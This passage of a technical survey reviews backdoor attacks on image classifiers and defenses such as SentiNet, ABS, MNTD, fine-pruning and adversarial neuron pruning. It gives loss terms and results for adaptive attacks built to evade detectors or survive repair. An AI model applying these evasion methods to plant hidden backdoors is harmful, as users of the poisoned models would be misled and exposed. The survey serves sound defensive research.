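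SentiNet's designers knew of two limits. A partly transparent patch that covered more than about 35% of the image could escape detection and still succeed 90% of the time, and triggers in several separate pieces or made for one image might also get through. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* later confirmed part of this by showing that heatmaps failed to find the regions its attack had altered. That attack is outside SentiNet's scope both because its triggers are not local and because they differ from image to image.

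### Training the heatmap to look elsewhere

Chou and colleagues assumed an attacker who knows exactly how SentiNet works, and they attacked each of its parts. In the most informative test, they optimized adversarial patches to both fool the model and avoid SentiNet's heatmap. At best, about 10% of attempts succeeded. The more strongly they optimized a patch to avoid the heatmap, the less often it fooled the model, and they concluded that attacking the heatmap would help an attacker very little.

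In that test, however, they left the model unchanged and altered only the patch. A training-control attacker can leave the patch alone and change the model. The blind attack described earlier does this by adding one more penalty to the training loss:

evasion loss = max(0, heatmap of the triggered image − heatmap of the clean image)

Both heatmaps show how much each region matters to the target label. The penalty applies to any region that matters more with the trigger than without it, so training moves the heatmap away from the trigger while the other loss terms keep the backdoor working.

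The nine-pixel trigger still made the ImageNet model classify images as "hen" 99.97% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only 0.3 percentage points, to 68.76%. The penalty shifted the heatmap's highlighted area from the trigger to other parts of the image. This evasion is within SentiNet's scope, which includes tampered models, adaptive attackers and small triggers that work on any image. The evidence consists of heatmaps, not a detection rate over many images, but SentiNet can't test a region that its first step doesn't find.

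The pasting step may still work, since these nine pixels make the model classify almost any image as a "hen". A defender could skip the heatmap and paste every part of the incoming image in turn, but this would require many more predictions per input, and the method was already slow.

### Later screens

Later screens disturb the input or the model in other ways. *SCALE-UP* (2023) multiplies the pixel values by increasing factors and flags an image if its label stays the same. It needs only the predicted label, not the probabilities, and few or no clean images, so a customer could use it on a model that runs on another company's servers. Lowering the model's confidence in the target label helps an attacker evade this screen only if scaling the pixels then changes the label, which makes the image look clean. A smaller margin between the target label and the alternatives makes that change more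 likely.

IBD-PSC scales the model's parameters instead of the image. *STEP* (2026) notes that this requires access to the model's internals, which users of an online service often lack. According to *The Eminence in Shadow* (2025), Beatrix examines correlations between activations to catch both universal and image-specific triggers. Catching the image-specific ones would address the largest gap in STRIP's scope.

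TeCo corrupts an image with blur, noise and other changes, and compares how severe each corruption must be before the prediction changes. A trigger often survives some corruptions much better than others, while a clean image tends to be affected more evenly. *TED-LaST* reports that adaptive attacks evade TeCo by making the model behave consistently across levels of corruption, much as Costales and colleagues evaded STRIP by making the model produce ordinary entropies.

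## How were ABS and MNTD, which scan the model itself, evaded?

Model scanners have to check a model before it is used, so unlike STRIP, they can't rely on someone submitting an input that contains the trigger. Neural Cleanse scans a model by altering images until the label changes. ABS examines the network's neurons, and MNTD examines its outputs on a few chosen inputs. Both ABS and MNTD were designed to defend against an attacker who controls training.

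### How ABS stimulates single neurons

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) named ABS, or artificial brain stimulation, after a 19th-century technique that applies electric current to parts of a brain and observes the response. In an artificial network, a neuron is a unit that outputs one number, its activation. The researchers reasoned that training on triggered images makes one or a few neurons respond strongly to the trigger. They assumed that a high activation in any one of these neurons is enough to produce the target label, whatever else is in the image.

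To find such neurons, ABS runs the network on at least one clean image per label. It then varies one neuron's activation, holds the rest of its layer fixed, and recomputes the network's outputs. Each neuron gets a lift for every label and one overall score:

lift = smallest increase in the label's output across images of other classes, with the neuron at its most effective activation

score = largest lift − second-largest lift

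Suppose stimulating one neuron raises the output for "80" by 8, 9 and 11 on three images, and its lift for every other label is at most 1. ABS takes the smallest increase as the lift because a trigger has to work on every image, so the neuron's lift for "80" is 8. ABS then subtracts the second-largest lift from the largest, which gives a score of at least 7. The subtraction is meant to rule out neurons for features that several classes share. A neuron that responds to red borders, with a lift of 8 for "stop" and 7 for "yield", would score only 1.

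ABS can set a neuron to an activation that no image would produce, so a high score doesn't prove there is a backdoor. For each of the ten highest-scoring neurons, ABS therefore searches for a small patch that excites the neuron while barely changing the other neurons in its layer. It can also search for a simple transformation of the whole image, such as a photo filter. ABS then applies the patch or transformation to other clean images and measures how many switch to the same label. If nearly all do, the model probably has a backdoor.

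### What the first tests of ABS measured

Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models across seven network designs and six datasets. They reported detection rates above 90% in most cases and often 100%, using one image per label. But the percentages in their comparison with Neural Cleanse are the average success rates of the reconstructed triggers, not the shares of models that ABS flagged.

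The distinction makes little difference here, because the scores of backdoored and clean models barely overlapped. For all but one combination of network, dataset and trigger, the reconstructed triggers worked on at least 90% of images. The exception was the BadNets traffic-sign model with the bomb trigger, at 77%. For clean models, the figure was never above 80%. Later tests, including *BELT* (2023), used a cutoff of 88%, which Qiu and colleagues took from the released ABS code. At that cutoff, ABS would have missed only the bomb model and flagged no clean models.

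The clean models with high scores had learned a strong natural shortcut. On CIFAR-10, the patches that ABS reconstructed looked like antlers, and pasting them onto images of other animals or vehicles made the network classify the images as deer. *Trojan Attacks and Defenses on Deep Neural Networks*, a Purdue University doctoral thesis, proposes a way to distinguish the features of complex planted triggers from natural features.

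ABS also needs an upper limit on the size of the patch. Liu and colleagues usually set this limit at 6% of the image. When the real trigger covered 25% of the image, raising the limit from 6% to 25% increased the share of images on which reconstructed triggers worked from 40% to 100%. A defender can raise the limit, but that might also raise the scores of clean models, which this test didn't include.

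Liu and colleagues tried to evade ABS with three adaptive attacks. Each added a penalty during training to spread the backdoor over many neurons, either by evening out the activations within a layer or by making triggered and clean images produce similar activations. ABS still detected all of these models, but only after Liu and colleagues responded to the attacks by having it examine 40 neurons instead of ten. Examining more neurons also makes it more likely that a clean model scores high by chance, and Liu and colleagues gave no false alarm rate for the larger search.

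### How MNTD learns what a backdoored model looks like

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presented MNTD, a method that avoids assumptions about neurons or trigger size. The defender trains thousands of practice models, called shadow models, and then trains a classifier to tell backdoored ones from clean ones. The paper appeared at a leading security conference in 2021.

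Xu and colleagues trained 2,048 clean and 2,048 backdoored shadow models for each task, using only 2% of the original training data. The backdoored ones had triggers with random shapes, positions, colors and degrees of transparency, and random target labels. MNTD describes each model f by its outputs on ten inputs, called queries, and a small neural network, the meta-classifier, turns this description into a score:

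score(f) = META(f(x₁), f(x₂), …, f(x₁₀))

For a task with ten classes, the description is a list of 100 numbers. The queries x₁ to x₁₀ start as random noise. Training adjusts them together with the meta-classifier until they become inputs on which clean and backdoored models produce different outputs. The defender needs access to the shadow models' internals for this training, but needs only the outputs of the model under inspection. For handwritten digits, the preparation took about 14 hours, and each check took less than three milliseconds.

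Xu and colleagues tested MNTD on images, speech, electricity records and film reviews. Its AUC averaged 0.97, ranging from 0.89 for film reviews to almost 1 for several other tasks. It also detected backdoors unlike those in the shadow models. Its AUC against all-to-all backdoors was at least 0.986 on all three datasets, although the backdoors in the shadow models each had a single target label.

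These results may not carry over to more capable models. The CIFAR-10 networks that MNTD inspected were only about 61% accurate, whereas Liu and colleagues' clean networks averaged between 89% and 93%. A harder test used photographs of dogs and cats, and the defender hadn't trained any shadow models of the design being inspected. The AUC in that test was between 0.81 and 0.90.

### The attack by MNTD's own designers

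Xu and colleagues then considered an attacker who knows the meta-classifier's weights and all ten queries. This attacker can calculate MNTD's score during training and add it to the loss:

total loss = ordinary loss + backdoor loss + λ × MNTD's score

Training then lowers the score along with the other losses. In Xu and colleagues' tests, the resulting models always evaded MNTD, with negligible loss of clean accuracy and attack success. Their threat model allows the attacker any strategy, so it includes this attack, which defeats the original method unless the defender can keep the meta-classifier secret.

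Xu and colleagues responded with MNTD-robust, which gives the meta-classifier random weights and trains only the queries. The defender can draw new weights for each inspection, so the attacker can't know the exact score in advance. They assumed that the attacker would draw a different set of random weights, train queries for it, and build a model that evades this substitute detector.

Against these attacks, MNTD-robust had an average AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.96 against ordinary backdoors. The lowest result was 0.76, for blended triggers on CIFAR-10, which means a randomly chosen backdoored model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one only about three times in four. Xu and colleagues described an attacker who uses only one substitute meta-classifier. An attacker might do better by training against many random meta-classifiers at once, so that the model learns to evade whatever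 they have in common.

### Triggers that need two features together

Liu and colleagues acknowledged that ABS could fail if a backdoor needed several neurons to act together, and they excluded attacks that combine triggers. Veldanda and Garg built such a backdoor for CIFAR-10 that works only if the image contains both a yellow triangle and a red square.

A simplified example shows why this is difficult for ABS. Suppose one neuron responds to the triangle and another to the square, and no image can raise either activation above 10. The model outputs the target label only if the two activations add up to more than 15. An image with both shapes reaches 20, but ABS varies one neuron at a time, so it would have to raise that neuron above 15 to change the label. ABS can set the activation that high artificially and may select the neuron as a candidate, but its search for a patch fails because no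 patch can produce that activation. If both neurons are in the same layer, the search also avoids activating the second one, because it tries to leave the rest of the layer unchanged.

This failure occurs because Veldanda and Garg's network responds only when both shapes are present, so a neuron that detects one of them can't activate the backdoor by itself. Splitting a trigger into pieces isn't enough to cause it. Liu and colleagues tested ABS on models with a trigger made of several separate pieces, and the patches it reconstructed worked 100% of the time.

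ABS failed to detect the backdoor in Veldanda and Garg's model, which had a clean accuracy of 87.7%. In *Detecting Backdoors in Neural Networks Using Novel Feature-Based Anomaly Detection*, Fu, Veldanda and colleagues (2020) also evaded ABS, using a box and a circle together as the trigger. The trigger worked 99.8% of the time, but neither shape worked alone. The model's clean accuracy was 88.5%, close to the 88.7% average of Liu and colleagues' clean networks of the same type, so evading ABS seems to have reduced accuracy little, if at all.

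The two studies share authors, and each tested ABS on only one model. Neither tested ABS on an ordinary backdoor for comparison, partly because the version of ABS that Veldanda and Garg had worked with only one dataset and one network design. But Liu and colleagues' high scores on the same dataset provide a rough baseline, and their stated assumption predicts the failure.

The obvious fix is to stimulate several neurons at once, but a layer with 1,000 neurons has 499,500 pairs, and a trigger might require three or more features. Liu and colleagues showed that ABS can reconstruct a trigger from several neurons when given the relevant ones, but left finding those neurons to future work.

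Fu and colleagues had more success screening inputs. Their defense uses clean images to train a replacement for the last part of the network, then rejects an input if the replacement's label differs from the original's or the input's internal features look unusual. This cut the success rate of the box-and-circle trigger to 0.1%, but it also lowered clean accuracy to 84.4%. With half as many clean images, the trigger still worked 37.6% of the time. A backdoor designed to evade this defense might succeed more often.

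*Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features* (2020), which Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov cite, builds a trigger from features that the network needs for its ordinary task. Suppose a network labels a photograph "truck" whenever it contains both a dog and an umbrella. A clean network would also have neurons that detect dogs and umbrellas, so finding them wouldn't reveal the backdoor. Only their joint effect on the label would be abnormal, and ABS doesn't examine joint effects. A defender who screens the training images by eye might also overlook the trigger, since both objects are ordinary.

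Two later attacks, CASSOCK and HCB, also rely on the relationship between the trigger and the rest of the image. According to *Isolate Trigger*, their triggers overlap with features of the source class or occur naturally alongside it. The paper says the attacks compromised all existing defenses, but tests on a limited number of defenses can't support such a broad claim.

### Removing the neurons that ABS finds

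In *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification* (2020), Cheng, Liu and colleagues trained a backdoor to avoid having a few compromised neurons. Three of the paper's four authors had also worked on ABS. Their attack, DFST, uses a style as its trigger. An image generator makes any photograph look as if it was taken at sunrise or sunset, and the change to each pixel depends on the photograph.

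An unusual trigger was not enough to evade ABS. After ordinary training on the restyled images, the network had learned only the trigger's simplest feature and gave the target label to any image with a purplish tint. ABS could reconstruct a color filter with the same effect.

Cheng and colleagues removed such shortcuts through repeated rounds of what they called detoxification. They compared activations with and without the trigger to find the compromised neurons, then trained a second generator to make images that activated those neurons. They added these images to the training data with their *correct* labels and retrained the network. After that, a purplish tint alone no longer produced the target label, so the network had to rely on subtler features of the style. They repeated the process until the second generator revealed no more simple features.

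The attacker runs something close to an automated version of the defender's search and repairs each weakness before releasing the model. The number of compromised neurons fell from round to round, especially in the early layers. The number that could individually be used to reconstruct a working trigger fell faster, which suggests that the remaining neurons had come to work in combination.

Before detoxification, the attack succeeded 85% to 99.9% of the time across nine models. Clean accuracy fell by at most 2.5 percentage points, and on some models it rose. Cheng and colleagues showed that attack success and clean accuracy both stayed high throughout detoxification for the six models on CIFAR-10 and traffic signs. Training the style generator took about five hours on one graphics card, and detoxification took another 1 to 2.5 hours.

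Cheng and colleagues reported that ABS, Neural Cleanse and a third scanner, ULP, all failed to detect the finished models, but they put the detection figures in their code repository rather than the paper. ABS could detect the model before detoxification, which is the clearest evidence that the adaptation mattered. DFST doesn't refute the original claim, because Liu and colleagues had limited ABS to simple image transformations. In the 2026 test described earlier, DFST's poisoned images still formed a separate group in the latent representation, so the attack didn't hide every trace of the backdoor.

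### Attacks inside ABS's threat model

An attacker can also evade ABS with a single patch and a single target label. *A Tale of Evil Twins* (2019) started from TrojanNN, an attack that designs a trigger to excite chosen neurons. The adaptive version takes the quantity that ABS minimizes when it searches for a trigger, adds it to the attacker's training objective, and then adjusts both the trigger and the network.

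On CIFAR-10, ABS detected the ordinary version of the attack with close to 100% accuracy, as Liu and colleagues had found. The adaptive version evaded ABS effectively, especially with larger triggers, which gave the attacker more pixels to adjust. The paper used its own implementation of ABS, which may differ from the original, but the high detection rate for the ordinary attack shows that it worked.

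Liu and colleagues' three adaptive attacks had failed, probably in part because they penalized general patterns of activation instead of targeting ABS's search directly. *TrojanZoo* (2020) supports the idea that more specific attacks work better. It adapted one flexible attack, IMC, to each of four defenses, including ABS and STRIP, and the adapted version did significantly better than the ordinary one against all four. Larger triggers again helped.

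*An Effective and Resilient Backdoor Attack Framework against Deep Neural Networks* (2024) reports attack success rates between 93.9% and 99.0% after ABS was used to find and switch off compromised neurons. ABS therefore worked poorly as a repair method against that attack. However, Liu and colleagues designed ABS to flag backdoored models, and these rates don't measure how often it would have flagged the ones in this test.

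### Evading three scanners with a white square

The attacks above target one scanner at a time or use triggers that the scanner's designers had excluded. *On Model Outsourcing Adaptive Attacks to Deep Learning Backdoor Defenses* (2024) sets the harder task of evading Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD with the same model, under the conditions that each defense is claimed to handle. The trigger is a small white square, much like the one in BadNets, and must work more than 97% of the time.

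The method combines what the paper calls trigger specificity enhancement and training regulation. The first seems to mean making the network respond to the exact trigger but not to similar patterns. A similar attack by Zhu and colleagues, described earlier, evaded Neural Cleanse, and ABS should have the same difficulty because it also searches for a trigger in small steps. The second seems to mean limiting how far training can change the network's ordinary behavior. That would matter more for MNTD, which looks for differences in the network's answers to its queries instead of reconstructing a trigger.

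The method evaded all three scanners at the required success rate. It also evaded FeatureRE and Beatrix, two newer defenses described earlier. The paper's abstract lists these five defenses and none that withstood the attack. FeatureRE's designers had argued that an attacker couldn't evade it without losing accuracy. The white-square models are a counterexample if they kept normal clean accuracy.

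The attack also won second prize in a 2022 competition whose organizers used the same three scanners, which is some evidence from outside the attackers' own tests. According to the competition page, CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the organizers ran several detectors on the submitted networks and compared them with clean networks they had held back. The networks that were hardest to detect won.

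The competition also shows that these scanners were no longer the best available. On the forum of CodaLab's *Trojan Detection Challenge*, the organizers reported that ABS and Neural Cleanse performed about as well as their MNTD baseline. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (2022), the organizers' overview, reports that participants in the detection part of the contest greatly improved on strong baselines. The white-square models that evaded the three scanners therefore might not have evaded the winning detectors.

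*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) presents a later method similar to MNTD, tested on data from this contest and from the US program. Like MNTD, it learns from examples of clean and backdoored models, but it classifies them by their weights instead of their outputs on queries. To make the weights comparable, it subtracts those of a reference model and sorts the values, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. The method needs no knowledge of the trigger, but an attacker who obtained the classifier could add its score to the training loss, as Xu and colleagues did with MNTD's.

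## Do fine-pruning and similar repairs remove a backdoor?

Users can reject a model that a scanner flags, but some have no good replacement. They may lack the training data or be unable to afford retraining. A repair changes the suspect model so that they can keep using it. Users can also apply a repair as a precaution, without first finding out whether the model has a backdoor.

### Pruning the quiet neurons

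In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) built on a finding from the BadNets study, which two of them had co-written. That study found that triggers activated neurons that were nearly inactive on clean images, so pruning those neurons might disable the backdoor without harming the model's performance on clean images. They also kept the BadNets threat model, in which the attacker trains the model for the user and can do anything except change the network's design or see the user's test data.

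To prune a model, the defender runs clean inputs through it and records the average activation of each neuron in the last convolutional layer, a type of layer that detects local patterns. The defender then removes neurons one at a time, starting with the least active, and stops when clean accuracy has fallen by a chosen amount. The first neurons removed respond to neither clean nor triggered inputs, so removing them changes nothing. The next ones respond only to the trigger, so removing them lowers the attack's success rate. After that, pruning starts to remove neurons needed for the ordinary task.

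Liu and colleagues tested pruning on three backdoored models. A face-recognition model identified anyone wearing a certain pair of sunglasses as one chosen person. A speech model labeled each spoken digit as the next one up when the recording contained a noise pattern. The attack on a traffic-sign model aimed for any wrong label when a sign had a Post-it on it. When the researchers stopped pruning after accuracy on clean inputs had fallen by 4%, attack success was 0% on faces, 13% on speech and 35% on traffic signs.

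### The pruning-aware attack

They then attacked their own defense. The attacker first trains the network on clean data and prunes the quiet neurons, as the defender would. Next, the attacker trains the smaller network on poisoned data, restoring a neuron whenever the network can't learn both the ordinary task and the backdoor. Finally, the attacker puts the other pruned neurons back, because the user expects the agreed design, and lowers their biases so that they stay silent on clean inputs.

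These restored neurons are decoys that a defender prunes first, while the backdoor sits in neurons that the ordinary task also uses. On face recognition, clean accuracy had fallen below 23% by the time pruning reduced attack success. On speech recognition, pruning until attack success fell to 13% reduced clean accuracy by 55%, compared with 4% for the attack without decoys. Adding the decoys did little to reduce attack success or clean accuracy before any defense, except on traffic signs, where attack success fell from 99.1% to 89.9% and clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.0%.

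Liu and colleagues replied by adding fine-tuning, a short period of further training on clean data. Fine-tuning alone has the opposite weakness to pruning. Gradient descent changes a neuron's weights only if some training input activates the neuron, so it leaves an ordinary backdoor's silent neurons almost untouched. In fine-pruning, the defender prunes first and then fine-tunes. An attacker who keeps the backdoor in separate neurons loses them to pruning, and one who hides it in shared neurons exposes it to fine-tuning. The table gives attack success rates:

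| Model | Ordinary attack, no defense | Ordinary attack, fine-tuning | Ordinary attack, fine-pruning | Pruning-aware attack, no defense | Pruning-aware attack, fine-tuning | Pruning-aware attack, fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

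Fine-pruning lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign results look worse partly because any wrong answer counted as a success for the attacker.

This is an early example of researchers designing a defense around an adaptive attack, and doing so improved the defense. But the pruning-aware attack targets only pruning. Liu and colleagues didn't build an attack against the combination of pruning and fine-tuning, which the standard in *Obfuscated Gradients* would require. They said such an attack would need weights from which further training on clean data leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor, and they couldn't rule out that such weights exist. In later studies, fine-pruning's results also varied widely with the training settings, even against BadNets.

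### The pruning repair in Neural Cleanse

Neural Cleanse comes with a different pruning method, which uses the trigger that the search has recovered. Fine-pruning ranks neurons by how quiet they are on clean inputs. Wang and colleagues instead ranked them by how much the recovered trigger changes their activation:

difference = |average activation on clean images − average activation on images with the recovered trigger|

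The defender removes the neurons with the largest differences first and stops when the recovered trigger no longer works.

On German traffic signs, Wang and colleagues cut attack success to nearly zero by removing about 30% of the neurons in the second-to-last layer, which lowered clean accuracy by 5.1 percentage points. The top 1% of neurons were enough to activate the backdoor on their own, but they had to remove far more, evidently because other neurons could take over. On YouTube Face, where that layer has only 160 neurons, pruning it lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 81.4%. Pruning the last convolutional layer worked better, with attack success below 1% and an accuracy loss below 0.8 points on all four BadNets models.

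Pruning neurons based on a recovered trigger depends on that trigger activating the same neurons as the real one. In a face-recognition model from the earlier attack that excites chosen neurons, removing 30% of the neurons cut the recovered trigger's success rate to 10.1%, but the real trigger still worked 87.3% of the time. Unlearning worked better for Wang and colleagues. In this method, the defender adds the recovered trigger to some clean images, keeps their correct labels, and briefly trains the model on them. It cut the real trigger's success rate to 6.7% or less in all six models.

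In *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning*, Tan and Shokri attacked the pruning repair. They gave the defender the real trigger, so a poor reconstruction couldn't explain any failure. Even so, the repair failed against ordinary backdoors in two of their four combinations of network and dataset, DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and VGG on traffic signs. In the VGG case, clean accuracy fell below 40% before the backdoor was gone. Tan and Shokri tested their attack only on the other two combinations, where the repair had worked against ordinary backdoors and so provided a valid baseline.

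The attacker first runs the repair on an ordinary backdoored model to learn which neurons it would remove. The attacker then retrains the model with an added penalty:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × distance between the activations and their targets

Each neuron's target is its old activation, multiplied by a small number k if the neuron carries the backdoor. Suppose a backdoor neuron averages 1 on clean images and 11 on triggered ones, a difference of 10. If k is 0.01, the averages become 0.01 and 0.11, and the difference shrinks to 0.1, which is probably smaller than that of many ordinary neurons. The next layer can compensate with a weight 100 times larger, so the backdoor still works.

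Without the adaptive attack, pruning a DenseNet traffic-sign model removed the backdoor completely and lowered clean accuracy by about eight points. With the attack, pruning removed useful neurons first. Clean accuracy collapsed, and attack success rose because fewer useful neurons were left to counteract the backdoor's signal. The more general discriminator method, described earlier, resisted pruning less well. On a VGG model trained on CIFAR-10, pruning eventually removed that method's backdoor, but by then clean accuracy had fallen to 20%.

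We can infer little about fine-pruning from these results. An attacker who shrinks a neuron's activations also makes the neuron less active on clean images, so fine-pruning might remove it early. Tan and Shokri didn't test this or attack unlearning.

### Attention distillation and adversarial neuron pruning

Two repairs from 2021 try to reach backdoor neurons without knowing the trigger. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, begin by fine-tuning a copy of the suspect model on clean data. This copy becomes the "teacher". The original model, the "student", then trains on the same data while also learning to match the teacher's attention maps. An attention map adds up the squared activations of all channels at each position in a layer, so it shows where in the image the layer responds most strongly. The student's loss is

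loss = ordinary loss + β × Σ over layers ‖A_teacher ÷ ‖A_teacher‖ − A_student ÷ ‖A_student‖‖

where A is the attention map and β sets the weight of the match. Li and colleagues argued that because a map combines every channel, matching it also affects backdoor neurons that respond only weakly to clean images. A comparison supports them. When the student matched the individual activations instead of the maps, BadNets still succeeded 98.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the maps.

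With 5% of the clean training data, attention distillation reduced average attack success across six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.5% to 80.8%. In the same tests, attack success after fine-pruning still averaged 67.0%. Li and colleagues thought this might be because their network's last convolutional layer had few neurons. The comparison favors distillation in that they set its parameter β separately for each attack, and a real defender wouldn't know which attack to set it for.

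Li and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that moved the BadNets trigger to the center of the image, where the model's attention normally goes. Distillation still cut the attack's success rate to 5.8% or less, while fine-tuning left it as high as 90.8%. This was a mild test, because the attacker changed only the trigger's position and brightness and trained the model in the ordinary way. They left stronger attacks to future work.

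In *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, Wu and Wang (2021) looked for neurons that are sensitive to small changes. They multiplied each neuron's weights and bias by numbers close to 1, chosen to cause as many errors as possible on clean images. Backdoored models made more errors than clean ones when changed this way, and most of their wrong predictions were the target label, although no image contained the trigger. A slightly larger weight or bias can activate an otherwise inactive backdoor neuron.

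Their repair gives every neuron a mask value between 0 and 1 and looks for the masks m that minimize

α × loss(m) + (1 − α) × worst loss(m) under small changes to the neurons

The first term preserves clean accuracy. The second favors low mask values for neurons that cause errors when changed. The defender then removes the neurons whose mask values fall below a threshold, without fine-tuning.

Using 500 clean CIFAR-10 images, adversarial neuron pruning cut the average success rate of six attacks from 97.6% to 1.2% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.5 points. Fine-pruning left the average attack success rate at 21.3%. None of the six attacks had been adapted to adversarial neuron pruning, so the results show only that it works against static attacks.

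### What remains after a repair

A low attack success rate shows that the original trigger no longer works on the repaired model. Two studies from 2024 examined whether the backdoor itself was also gone.

Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared repaired models with the backdoored models they came from. They first found the neurons that the trigger affected most in the backdoored model. They then measured how similarly these neurons responded to triggered images in the two models. With S for this similarity in one layer, their backdoor existence coefficient is

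coefficient = average over layers of (S(repaired, backdoored) − S(clean, backdoored)) ÷ (1 − S(clean, backdoored))

The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored model and 0 for a clean one. If S is 0.4 for the clean model and 0.85 for the repaired one in every layer, the coefficient is (0.85 − 0.4) ÷ (1 − 0.4) = 0.75. Zhu and colleagues found that the coefficient stayed high for many repaired models whose attack success was close to zero. Measuring it requires the trigger, the original backdoored model and a clean model, so it is a research tool rather than a test a user could run.

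Similar activations don't prove that an attacker can still use the backdoor, so Zhu and colleagues searched for a small change to the trigger, the same for every image, that would make it work again. They tried this with full access to the repaired model and with access only to its output scores, using up to 10,000 queries per image. The table shows average attack success on CIFAR-10 across seven attacks. It covers attention distillation and four newer methods that fine-tune the model in more elaborate ways.

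| Repair | Original trigger | Modified trigger, full access | Modified trigger, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention distillation | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.4% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

A small optimized change can also fool a clean model, so these numbers alone don't prove that the backdoors survived. Zhu and colleagues ran the same attack on models that had never had a backdoor. With full access on CIFAR-10, it succeeded 85.0% of the time on clean models and 93.9% on repaired ones. With queries only, the rates were 57.0% and 59.9%. Most of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore doesn't depend on a leftover backdoor. The evidence for surviving backdoors is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes. With full access, the attack succeeded 39.8% of the time on clean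 models and 71.0% on repaired ones. With queries only, the rates were 14.0% and 40.8%.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) used a test that distinguishes repaired models from clean ones more clearly. They trained each model for five more passes over 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the target label. Clean models barely learned the backdoor from so few examples, but repaired models relearned it quickly. Attack success returned to an average of about 82% in models repaired with adversarial neuron pruning and 85% in those repaired with FST.

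A second comparison used an idealized repair that fine-tunes the model on images with the real trigger and correct labels. In the main CIFAR-10 test, attack success was 1.3% after this repair and only 2.2% after the extra training. A backdoored model can therefore lose its tendency to relearn the backdoor, but this repair requires the trigger, which a defender normally doesn't have.

An attacker usually can't retrain a user's repaired model, although a user who later fine-tunes it on poisoned data could do the same thing by accident. Min and colleagues also trained a generator to make a small change to each triggered image that imitates the effect of retraining. It raised attack success on repaired models by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean models or on images without the trigger. The small effect on clean models is partly by design, because the training objective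 penalized changes that also fooled the model from the idealized repair. The result still shows that triggered images can exploit something in repaired models that clean models lack. An attacker needs a retrained copy of the repaired model to build the generator. A generator made for one repair succeeded 32.1% of the time against models with other repairs.

The attack success rate therefore measures the relevant danger if the attacker has only a fixed sticker and the model never changes again. A low rate is much weaker evidence of safety if the attacker can adjust the trigger or the model will be trained further.

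Min and colleagues explained the relearning by measuring attack success in models along a straight line between the backdoored weights and the repaired ones. At the halfway point, attack success was above 20% for most repairs but at or below 2% for the idealized repair. Their repair, Path-Aware Minimization, is meant to move the model farther from the backdoored weights. It reconstructs a likely trigger, adds it to correctly labeled images, and computes each training update at a point slightly closer to the backdoored model, where the backdoor is stronger. In the main CIFAR-10 test, attack success was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after the retraining that had revived backdoors following other repairs. Clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 92.7%.

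### A backdoor built to survive repair

The attackers in those studies start after the repair, but an attacker who controls training can prepare the model for it. *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 existing attacks against nine repairs on CIFAR-10, and every attack failed against at least one repair. Many of these attacks hide the trigger in the image or mix the latent representations, but they still leave a few neurons that respond to the trigger much more strongly than the rest. A repair can find and change those neurons.

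Their own attack, Grond, removes this weakness during training. After each pass over the data, the attacker estimates how strongly each neuron could react to a change in its input, then resets the weights of unusually sensitive neurons to their layer's average. Training has to rebuild the backdoor without those neurons, and over many rounds the backdoor spreads across the whole network. The pruning-aware attacker of 2018 also pruned during training, but concentrated the backdoor in a small set of active neurons, where fine-tuning could weaken it.

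The table compares attack success after several repairs. Adaptive-Blend is the data-only attack that evaded the latent-space filters.

| Repair | BadNets | Adaptive-Blend | Grond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 99.7% | 98.0% |
| Fine-pruning | 71.7% | 95.5% | 99.7% |
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 1.1% | 67.7% | 94.0% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.0% | 98.7% | 94.3% |
| I-BAU | 76.0% | 37.3% | 93.9% |
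| FT-SAM | 2.8% | 22.4% | 80.1% |
| FST | 13.1% | 1.2% | 99.9% |
| BTI-DBF (trigger reconstruction and unlearning) | 13.1% | 7.1% | 99.0% |

Grond's clean accuracy before repair was 93.4%, slightly above the 93.1% for BadNets. When Xu, Liu and colleagues reduced the share of altered training images to 0.5%, the attack still succeeded at least 76.9% of the time after each of the nine repairs. FT-SAM was the most effective repair on CIFAR-10. It also reduced attack success on German traffic signs from 95.4% to 71.8%, but the repaired model would still be unsafe to use in both cases.

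This result directly refutes adversarial neuron pruning as a defense. Wu and Wang designed it for models from an untrusted trainer, and it stopped BadNets in the same tests, but it failed once an attacker trained against this kind of defense. The evidence against fine-pruning is weaker, because BadNets already had a 71.7% success rate after fine-pruning in this setup.

Grond's success probably doesn't come mainly from its trigger pattern. The pattern is faint and optimized to push images toward the target label, so it might account for some of the success, as in Zhu and colleagues' attack on clean models. But AdvDoor, one of the 12 earlier attacks, also uses an optimized pattern, and FT-SAM cut AdvDoor's success to 1.2%. Xu, Liu and colleagues found that adding their training step to other attacks made most of the backdoors harder to remove.

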